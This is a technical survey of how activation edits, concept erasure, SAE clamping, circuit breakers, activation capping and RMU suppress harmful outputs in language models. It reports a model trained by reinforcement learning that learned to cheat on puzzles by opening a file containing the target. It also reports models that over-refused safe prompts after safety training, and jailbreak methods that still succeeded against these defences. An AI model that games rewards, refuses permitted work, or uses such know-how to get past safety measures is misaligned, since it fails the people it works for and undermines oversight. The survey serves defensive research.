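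This test left the embedding and the earlier positions in place, so the few remaining components still received a lot of information. Oskin also ran the opposite test, in which removing thirteen particular components changed the prediction but removing thirteen random ones did not. For a single token, then, which components are suppressed can matter far more than how many.

Tests of single predictions may overstate how well an edited model preserves a longer answer. In Lad and colleagues' experiment, the model predicted each token from ordinary dataset text rather than its own output, so one wrong token could not lead to another. If an edited model picked the original token 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only about 0.6 per cent of the time. An answer with different wording could still have the same meaning, but it could also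 contain errors.

*What Layers When* (2025) skipped layers for randomly chosen tokens in a Llama assistant with 3 billion parameters. The score fell much more on tests where the model writes out its answer (from 36.5 to 0.5, with 20 per cent less computation) than on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers (from 46.3 to 34.7, with 15 per cent less computation).

Models also differ in how well they tolerate skipped layers. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), skipping two layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 62 to 51 per cent, and skipping four lowered it to 26 per cent. LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model that does not write strictly from left to right, fell only from 79 to 74 per cent with four layers skipped. Broad suppression can clearly stop a model from writing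 good answers, but on these results it would also stop good answers to harmless requests.

### Early and late edits

Attention at each layer reads the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. Editing the residual stream after layer 5 of an 80-layer model can therefore change the cached keys and values in the 75 later layers. Editing it after layer 60 can change them in only the last 20 layers, so the first 60 still hold unedited keys and values for the prompt.

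How much this matters depends on which layers still need the earlier positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this on 32-layer models with between 6 and 7 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they replaced the residual streams of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length, leaving the current token's stream unchanged.

| Task | When random vectors did little or no harm |
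|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | In about the top 30 per cent of layers |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | Only in about the top 10 per cent |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | From layers 25–27 in Llama2-7B; never fully harmless in Mistral-7B or Yi-6B |
| Summarising a news article | In the top layers of Yi-6B; harmful in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B |

Replacing the streams too early often reduced performance to chance. Performance rose from chance to nearly normal abruptly on the capitals task and gradually on arithmetic.

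Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the residual stream at the word "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the replacement came before roughly the top third of the layers, but "Rome" if it came later, because the current position had already collected the information needed for the answer. Suppressing only the prompt in late layers would fail for the same reason.

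The arithmetic results were again different. When the researchers removed all attention from the upper layers, some models could still name capitals, but accuracy on the sums fell to chance.

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, and their results support the same conclusion, since the late layers mattered for the current token but barely for later ones. They also compared what each later layer added to the residual stream after a skip with what it added in a normal run. They used the largest change across all positions and prompts so they would also detect layers that matter only occasionally.

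Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half changed much less. So the late layers seem to adjust next-token probabilities largely independently of one another.

Another intervention, residual erasure, replaces one token's stream at one layer with an average over many maths problems. The resulting change in the model's prediction on the answer tokens shows how far up the network the prediction still depends on information from that token. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic problem mattered up to about the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

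Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that influenced later tokens were at about the same depth for easier and harder questions. They compared maths problems of different difficulty and questions that required different numbers of facts, using 20 examples per level.

An operator who suppresses only late layers therefore has to do so at every step. Suppose an edit at layer 70 stops a harmful token at one step, and the operator then turns the edit off. The next token starts from its own embedding and passes through 70 unedited layers, attending in each to keys and values that the edit did not change. The earlier edit can still affect the output because the model now continues from a different token, but it has little other effect.

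Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that when a fact takes several tokens to write, the first token needs more layers than the rest. Even suppression at every late layer might therefore change the start of an answer more than its continuation.

Early suppression lasts longer because most layers then store keys and values computed from the edited stream. But the model also relies on its early layers for almost everything else, so an edit that removes a lot there can damage every answer. A small early edit may instead fade before it reaches the output. Oskin found that a vector added before the second layer of his model kept only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. He added vectors rather than removing anything, so a suppressed direction might behave differently.

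### From facts to harmful answers

Most of these experiments check whether a model still produces a particular token or short answer. If an edit changes "Rome" to "Paris", the answer is wrong, but dangerous instructions can still work after many changes of wording. However, long instructions also have more places for an error, and one wrong quantity could make them useless. It is therefore unclear whether harmful text would be easier or harder to suppress than a fact.

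When a component that supports a harmful answer is suppressed, other parts of the model may take over its role and bring the answer back. This self-repair could also preserve a refusal if the suppressed component supports refusal. Even without self-repair, if a model encodes a harmful concept in several places, suppressing one may leave the others intact.

The detailed measurements of self-repair come mostly from small or older models, and none of the experiments above involved suppressing a component behind a harmful answer and having a judge read the model's output. The 70 per cent recovery in the Chinchilla model was in the score of one token, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often a harmful answer would return.

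## Does removing one direction or feature remove the behaviour?

Self-repair and redundancy concern parts of a network, such as layers and attention heads. Many safety methods instead change the contents of the residual stream. Researchers find a direction or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature associated with harmful output, then remove or clamp it. Even if the harmful output then disappears, the model may still be able to produce it another way.

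Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, separate two easily confused claims about a feature. A feature is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if, while it stays suppressed, no permitted change elsewhere in the stream can bring the behaviour back.

A single prompt can show that a direction or feature is a handle on a harmful answer, if the model gives the answer normally but not after the edit. To be a bottleneck, the direction or feature must be necessary for the answer on every prompt and in every state the rest of the stream could be in. Even if the edit works on a thousand test prompts, the model may have another route to the same answer that none of those prompts used.

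### A concept stored twice

Suppose the residual stream is (2, 1, 2), where the first two coordinates hold the same concept and the third holds something unrelated. If we simplify normalisation to dividing the vector by its length, which is 3, the normalised stream is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67).

Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 1, 2), which has a length of about 2.24 and normalises to (0, 0.45, 0.89). The surviving copy of the concept rises from 0.33 to 0.45 without being edited, because normalisation now divides by a smaller number. RMSNorm would give larger values but the same ratio.

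Suppose a later component adds the first two normalised coordinates and promotes a harmful token if the total is above 0.5. The same edit then works on some prompts and fails on others, depending on how much unrelated content the stream holds.

| Stream | Total before the edit | Total after removing the first coordinate | Harmful token after the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.45 | No |
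| (2, 1, 1) | 1.22 | 0.71 | Yes |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.34 | 1.00 | Yes |

If we tested only the first prompt, removing the first coordinate would appear to work. Removing both coordinates brings the total to 0 in every row, so the pair is a complete bottleneck in this toy model, while the first coordinate alone influences the behaviour without fully controlling it.

An operator could also project out one direction that covers both copies, v = (2, 1, 0)/√5. This turns (2, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2), which contains none of the concept. But if a prompt produces the copies in other proportions, say (1, 2, 2), the same projection gives (−0.6, 1.2, 2), which keeps 60% of the second copy. Projecting out one direction removes a concept completely only if the concept always lies along that direction.

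### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure chooses what to remove from data, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. It starts from a set of activations with labels, such as "harmful prompt" and "harmless prompt", and changes each activation x as follows:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes a single direction. It changes the activations least, in average squared distance, of all linear edits of this kind that achieve the guarantee.

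The edit guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the label from the edited activations better than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the two classes have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, and with a convex error measure, its average error over the class is at least the error at that score. So if both classes have the same average activation, giving every example the score at that average does at least as well as the classifier.

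However, this guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and a transformer can also compute nonlinear functions. Suppose that along some direction every harmless prompt has the value 0, while half of the harmful prompts have +1 and the other half −1. Both classes average 0, so the guarantee holds. But two neurons of an ordinary MLP can compute the absolute value, which separates the classes perfectly.

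Something like this happened in an image model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the model to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where the background always matched the type of bird. They applied the erasure to the background at the ninth layer, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

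A newly fitted linear probe scored only 0.59 at the edited layer, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could again distinguish the two kinds of background. The two kinds had the same average activation but varied around it in different directions, and the next layers made that difference linearly detectable again.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the class averages may differ again on new prompts. They also prove that equal averages overall don't imply equal averages within each group, and that if the concept correlates with the task, no edit can achieve both and keep the linear information the task needs.

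A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 per cent of the harmful prompts and 20 per cent of the harmless ones are about chemistry, and the rest are about cooking. Along one direction, harmless prompts score 1 if they are about chemistry and 0 if they are about cooking, and harmful prompts score 0.6 less than harmless ones on the same topic. Harmful and harmless prompts then both average 0.2, so erasure would leave this direction unchanged. Yet among chemistry prompts, the harmful ones score 0.4 and the harmless ones 1, so a linear classifier that also has access to the topic can separate them.

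In practice, He and colleagues found such leftovers, though in image models. They tested four models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After erasure, all four models still held information about the erased attribute within groups. An overall test understated this information more when the two attributes were more strongly linked.

Later layers can rebuild a concept erased at one layer, so *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure to each layer in turn. On the fitted data, this prevents linear functions from recovering the concept at any layer, but nonlinear functions may still recover it.

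### Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

SAE features allow more targeted edits than a single direction drawn from averages, since researchers can often label them. To clamp one, the operator runs the encoder E on the stream h, sets the chosen feature to a fixed value, and runs the decoder D to turn the features back into a vector. The SAE never reproduces the stream exactly, so standard practice adds back the part it missed:

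new h = D(clamped features) + (h − D(E(h)))

The bracketed term is the part of the stream that the SAE fails to represent. Leaving it out would remove that part on every prompt, even with no feature clamped. Adding it back keeps that part in the stream, but the clamp does not affect anything it contains.

Suppose the stream is again (2, 1, 2), and the SAE has a feature for the first coordinate and one for the third, but none for the second. It reconstructs (2, 0, 2), and the remainder is (0, 1, 0). Clamping the first feature at zero gives (0, 0, 2), and adding the remainder gives (0, 1, 2). The SAE's readings would show the concept as fully off, while the second copy is still in the stream.

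In an early test, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, 2024) clamped a feature in gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. They wanted the model to fail questions from a test of hazardous biology knowledge but still do well elsewhere. The feature was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, with values up to about 11. One of the questions was about antibiotic resistance in bats.

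Clamping the feature at zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when the clamp reached −10 to −15. By about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Its score on unrelated questions didn't drop even at −30.

Setting a feature to zero directly tests whether the answer depends on it, and for this question, it didn't. Clamping the feature at −20 does more than remove it, because the clamp adds a large vector in the opposite direction, so it is closer to steering. The feature could therefore be used to change the answer, even though it wasn't necessary for it.

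Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the particular vector mattered. In a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, replacing the features' output vectors with random ones made the method much less effective. In gemma-2b-it it made little difference, so some of the effect there may have come from disturbing the stream in general. In both models, the edit left the weights unchanged, and they still contained the knowledge.

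On the name task from the previous section, Cui and colleagues report that behaviour suppressed by an SAE clamp in GPT-2 Small could return in 37 of 37 cases while the clamp was still active. The clamped features are therefore not a complete bottleneck for that task. The result doesn't measure how often the behaviour would return by itself in ordinary use.

### How training brings a removed concept back

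All the edits described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. If an operator removes a concept, further training with the edit in place can undo the removal.

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked out why in a two-layer linear model. The first layer computes Wx from the input x. A fixed projection P then removes the direction that holds an unwanted concept, and an output layer with weights w makes the prediction:

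prediction = w · (P W x)

Let β be the weight that the best linear predictor would give the concept, which measures how useful the concept is for the task. Just after the removal, the prediction is wrong by exactly the concept's missing contribution. Each training step corrects the error a little, and changes the way the first layer writes the concept by:

learning rate × β × P w

The vector P w is the part of the output weights that the projection leaves in place. The new copy of the concept therefore grows in a direction that the projection doesn't affect and that the output layer already uses. The old copy gets no correction and stays where it was. The first step doesn't require any trace of the concept to survive the projection, so regrowth starts immediately.

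For example, let P w be (0, 0.6, 0.8), β be 0.5, the learning rate be 0.01 and the concept's variance be one. Each step adds about (0, 0.003, 0.004) to the concept's encoding. After ten steps, the concept's influence on the prediction is back to about a tenth of its best value.

The same pressure to reintroduce the concept exists in networks with a residual stream. It reaches every block before the projection because the residual additions carry the error signal back unchanged. The pressure depends on the concept being useful for the training task, so there is none if β is zero.

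An obvious remedy is to periodically find the concept's new direction and remove that too. In the bird classifier, doing this every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from about 85 to 95 per cent. But in a small residual network with nonlinear layers, the result depended on how often Fel and colleagues updated the projection. Finding and removing the direction again at the end of training shows whether the network still relied on a linear copy of the concept.

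| Time between updates | Share of the concept's variation a linear probe recovers | Accuracy after a fresh removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90–93% | about 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 80% |

The best possible accuracy was about 81 per cent with the concept and 65 per cent without it. With rare updates, the network rebuilt the concept linearly, and removing it again also damaged useful features that shared its direction. With frequent updates, the network kept using the concept in a nonlinear form that a linear probe could barely detect but a nonlinear probe could read almost perfectly. These figures come from a single run of a toy network.

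The language-model results are less extreme. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B to lower a harmfulness probe's score on their own activations. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. The information about harmfulness had mostly moved to where the original probe could no longer detect it.

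The models also gave fewer harmful answers, so a concept can remain in the residual stream without bringing the behaviour back. But an operator could no longer trust the original probe's readings.

### Content that stays readable when the model avoids it

Operators often suppress a topic by telling the model not to mention it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied how this instruction affects the residual stream, without editing any activations. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid.

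The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 17 categories of concepts. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes to detect each concept and excluded answers in which the model named the forbidden thing. The probes had an average AUC of 0.86 on held-out prompts of all kinds. This shows that the probes could detect the concepts in general, but it doesn't measure how much survives suppression.

To measure that, the researchers compared prompts that forbade a concept with matched prompts that didn't mention it. At the last token, the probe's score (from 0 to 1) was up to 0.28 higher when the prompt forbade the concept. The difference was largest at layer 3 and faded in later layers. When they averaged activations over all tokens, the difference reached 0.63 and stayed high through nearly the whole network.

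Some of this is expected, because a prompt that says "do not mention knives" contains the word "knives", and an average over all tokens includes that word's position. However, the scores were also higher when the prompt described the concept without naming it. The models' answers were also measurably closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, even though they avoided the word.

The absence of a word from the output is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent from the stream. But as with the logit lens, later layers may not use what a probe can read. In the toy network above, a probe could still read the nonlinear copy of the concept, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent when only a linear output layer followed, because that layer could not use the copy.

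### Suppressing harm can weaken refusal

To refuse dangerous requests, a model has to tell them apart from harmless ones. Fel and colleagues write that the model must rely on recognising harmfulness while not expressing harmful content. Removing the concept of harm from the residual stream to make the model safer may therefore remove what triggers refusals.

The knowledge needed for a harmful answer, such as chemistry or programming, can lie in directions that the edit doesn't change. The concept of harm may be closer to a bottleneck for refusing than for answering.

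Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness has this role. In three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model is about to refuse it. The harmfulness direction was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction was clearest at the last token of the whole prompt.

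Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction could make the models refuse them. To check whether this changed more than the wording of the reply, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request about whether it could cause harm. A model would normally answer no. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards yes, so it changed how the model classified the request. The answer still tended to be "no" with steering along the refusal direction, which mostly pushed the model towards refusal words.

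If adding to the harmfulness signal produces refusals, subtracting from it should make refusals less likely. This is an inference from the steering results, and the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the edit.

The signal is also spread over many layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fitted a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at each layer of four open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts' scores along these directions stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily, while harmless prompts' scores stayed flat or fluctuated. The rise began at about layer 7 for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and at about layer 19 for social stereotypes. An edit at one middle layer would thus come after the model had begun to represent some kinds of harm but before it had begun to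 represent others.

Reading the harmfulness signal is safer than removing it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector that performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text.

*REINS* (2026) combines suppression with a push towards refusal, on the grounds that suppressing the harmful continuation doesn't guarantee a coherent refusal. For each prompt, the method finds the SAE features that support the harmful continuation, rather than those that recognise harm in the request, and sets them to zero. It also adds features that are active when the model writes refusals, except any that are also active during unsafe answers, and adds them only at a fixed number of initial positions.

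### Where control through features has held up

Cui and colleagues consider SAE features valuable for diagnosis, for locating a mechanism and for local edits. They object only to treating a successful clamp as proof that the behaviour is gone.

Removing a direction works best when the rest of the model has few ways to work around the edit. Fel and colleagues tested this with a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and a model trained on them in the ordinary way got 33 per cent of cases right in the worst-performing group of patients. Training on balanced data raised this to 56 per cent.

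Erasing the drain direction closed most of that gap. The image encoder was frozen, so it could not re-encode the drain during training, and the layer after the edit was linear, so it could not use a nonlinear copy. Neither condition holds in the middle layers of a language model. The nearest equivalent is an edit after the last layer with the weights fixed, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow.

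Another approach uses a feature as a signal during training and leaves it in the residual stream. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles where the model could cheat by opening a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, raised the cheating rate from about 15 to 100 per cent of attempts. When the researchers reduced the reward by a score based on an internal cheating direction, cheating almost vanished, and the models solved 96 to 98 per cent of puzzles honestly.

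The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, which had a similar forbidden file. The original model opened that file in 30 per cent of attempts, and the models trained with the internal score did so in at most 0.4 per cent. A control with a random direction didn't prevent cheating on the number puzzles, so the choice of direction mattered.

For harmful answers, the same approach lowered a judge's harmfulness score for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.70 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here Fel and colleagues computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not lower the score by changing how that copy represented the concept. After training, the original harmfulness probe still had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 before.

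The trained models refused more harmless requests, rejecting between 14 and 20 per cent of a set of safe prompts. With much longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored low for harmfulness.

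## How far have suppression methods reduced harmful answers in tests?

Researchers have tested three suppression methods on large sets of harmful requests or hazardous questions. Activation capping edits the residual stream while the model writes. Circuit breakers and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) use further training to change the weights so that the model disrupts its own stream when harmful content comes up, without any editing while it runs.

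Percentage reductions can mislead because a 60 per cent fall in the harmful-answer rate could be from 80 to 32 per cent of prompts or from 5 to 2 per cent. The rate also depends on the prompts, the model and the judge, so the figures for one method don't apply directly to another.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Chat models are trained to play a character, the helpful assistant. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play someone else, such as a criminal who would answer the request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the residual stream.

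Researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. For each character, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the answers to get a vector. They then subtracted the average of these vectors from the average for the model's normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The stream's component along this axis is high when the model behaves as usual and low when it is deep in another role.

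Harmful answers are more common when a model's value on the assistant axis is low, but the role it is playing also matters. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a question, then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role produced more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far the model has moved from its usual role, which is related to harm but not the same thing.

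Capping stops the component along the axis from falling too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream after a layer's MLP, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, and τ is the lower limit on that component.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the floor τ is 2. A stream of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along v. This is above the floor, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the stream doesn't change. A stream of (1, 0.5) has a component of only 1, so the minimum is −1 and the formula adds v to the stream. The result is (1.6, 1.3), which has a component of 2 along v.

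The edit leaves the component at right angles to v unchanged at 0.5. The activation may still contain whatever the model has computed about the request, and capping relies on the model handling that information as the assistant would.

Lu and colleagues set τ using 912,000 answers, some given as the assistant and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components along the axis, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average component for normal answers is also at about the 25th percentile, so the cap probably raises the components of some normal answers slightly too.

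Lu and colleagues found that capping a single layer had no useful effect, possibly because later layers undid part of the edit, as they do in self-repair. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). Both ranges are in the last third of the network, where an edit has to stay on for the whole answer. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a role-play jailbreak and a harmful question. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to such jailbreaks between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time. When asked the questions without a jailbreak, they gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human's on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200.

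Capping lowered the harmful-answer rate in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 per cent. Given the starting rates, between about a quarter and just over a third of the jailbreaks still worked. A capped model facing these jailbreaks was much more likely to give a harmful answer than an uncapped model asked without a jailbreak.

The cap did not reduce overall performance on four other tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores a little.

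Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these same tests. The best setting in such a comparison usually scores well partly by chance, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. All the jailbreaks worked by changing the model's role, which capping is meant to prevent, so the result is little evidence of how well capping works against other kinds. The models had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off, and none was a leading system.

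### Capping in other languages

The floor is based on answers in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether it suits other languages. They computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions that another model had translated.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two separately computed English axes had a similarity of 0.969. The axes for the other 30 languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. At the middle layer, pushing the stream one unit along the English axis therefore moves it less than 0.4 units along the Swahili axis.

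The floor transferred even less well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured where the model's normal state lies on the English axis in each language, averaging over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. It was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and it tended to be lowest in the languages with the least text on the web.

An operator who used the English floor everywhere would therefore change the stream during ordinary answers in all 30 languages, rather than mainly in unusual cases. The changes would be largest in the languages the model was trained on least. They could suppress harmful answers or damage harmless ones, and measuring activations doesn't show which. Yoo and colleagues suggest that operators may need to calibrate the floor for each language.

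One test measured harmful answers under ordinary steering. It combined a well-known role-play jailbreak with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1 per cent of the requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9 per cent.

Here the English axis did almost as well as each language's own axis. The own-language axis was reliably better at only one strength, where it lowered the rate by a further 1.8 percentage points. So a direction found in English may work in other languages, even if a threshold found in English does not.

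### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They trained models to move into a different internal state whenever the models process harmful content, instead of editing the residual stream during use. They call the main version representation rerouting.

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama, extra examples of refusals. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model and compared its residual stream with that of the model in training. For harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

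L_harm = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

For the retain set, it is the distance between the two vectors:

L_retain = ‖h_original − h_new‖

Suppose the original vector for a piece of harmful text is (3, 4). If the new model produces (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. Any vector at a wider angle also has a loss of zero, because the formula counts negative similarities as zero.

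This loss compares each harmful state with its own original version, so unlike projecting out a direction, it doesn't assume that all harmful content lies along one line.

A state at a right angle to the original can still contain all of the original's information. For example, rotating every vector by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (4, −3) and loses nothing. The new state is presumably unusable because later layers can't extract that information. Zou and colleagues applied the harmful-text loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added matrices in the layers up to the 20th. The layers above kept their old weights, so they could not adapt to the new states.

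The balance between the losses changes during training. At step t of T, the total is:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain

For Llama, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on L_harm fell from 10 to 5 during training while the weight on L_retain rose from 0 to 5. Training therefore focused first on disrupting the harmful states, then increasingly on preserving the ordinary ones. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

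Zou and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to measure how often models gave harmful answers without an attack and under nine kinds of attack.

| Test | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Requests in other languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
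| Jailbreaks refined by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacks on the input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The averages fell by 87 per cent for Mistral and 90 per cent for Llama. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so the highest remaining rate also matters. For Mistral it was 23.3 per cent, more than twice the average.

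The models lost little ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Llama's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53. Llama's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained to resist one particular attack gave harmful answers more often, at an average rate of 31.7 per cent, and scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.00.

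The models also refused more harmless requests. In a sample of 500 real conversations, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, and Mistral's rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

Zou and colleagues claim that the method works against unseen attacks. The table supports this in one sense, since the training text contained none of the attacks. But the developers ran these tests themselves, on attacks they selected, and had used attack prompts from another part of HarmBench to choose the training settings. They also tested only single requests, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation.

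The results also depend on the type of harm in the training text. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, and each model resisted its own category well. Protection against the other categories depended on how similar they were to the training text. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities gave better protection against other harms than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. An operator therefore can't assume that the low averages hold for a kind of harm that the training text left out.

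The method also reduced compliance with harmful requests in models that call software functions or read images. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 100 harmful tasks that it could carry out by calling functions, such as one that sends emails. It complied with 58 per cent before the training and 8 per cent after. When they forced its answer to begin with a function call, it complied with 82 per cent before the training and 14 per cent after. A model that reads images was given harmful requests with pictures designed to make it comply. It complied with 91.0 per cent before the training and 14.3 per cent after.

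Zou and colleagues also tested a method that reads the model's residual stream without changing the model. They trained probes to recognise harmful content and replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as a probe flagged any token. They set the threshold so that the probes stopped about as many harmless conversations as the circuit breakers did.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
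| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

These harmful-answer rates are averages over five of the ten tests. A small nonlinear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, achieved most of the reduction that circuit breakers did. None of the attacks targeted the probe, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

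### RMU and hazardous knowledge

RMU targets what a model knows about a dangerous subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a risk.

RMU pushes the residual stream towards one fixed random vector whenever the text is about a hazardous subject. At a chosen layer, the two losses are:

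L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_original‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

Here u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain and changes the weights in only three layers. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from public code as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text.

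Researchers found that increasing the length (norm) of the residual stream vector in early layers makes it hard for later layers to process. The reason may be normalisation, as with entropy neurons. If RMU training adds a vector at right angles to the stream and ten times as long, normalisation shrinks the original contents to about a tenth of their usual size. RMU can therefore suppress the contents of the stream without deleting them.

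| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Zephyr's biology score was 38.7 points above that before RMU and 6.2 points above it afterwards, so the model lost about 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

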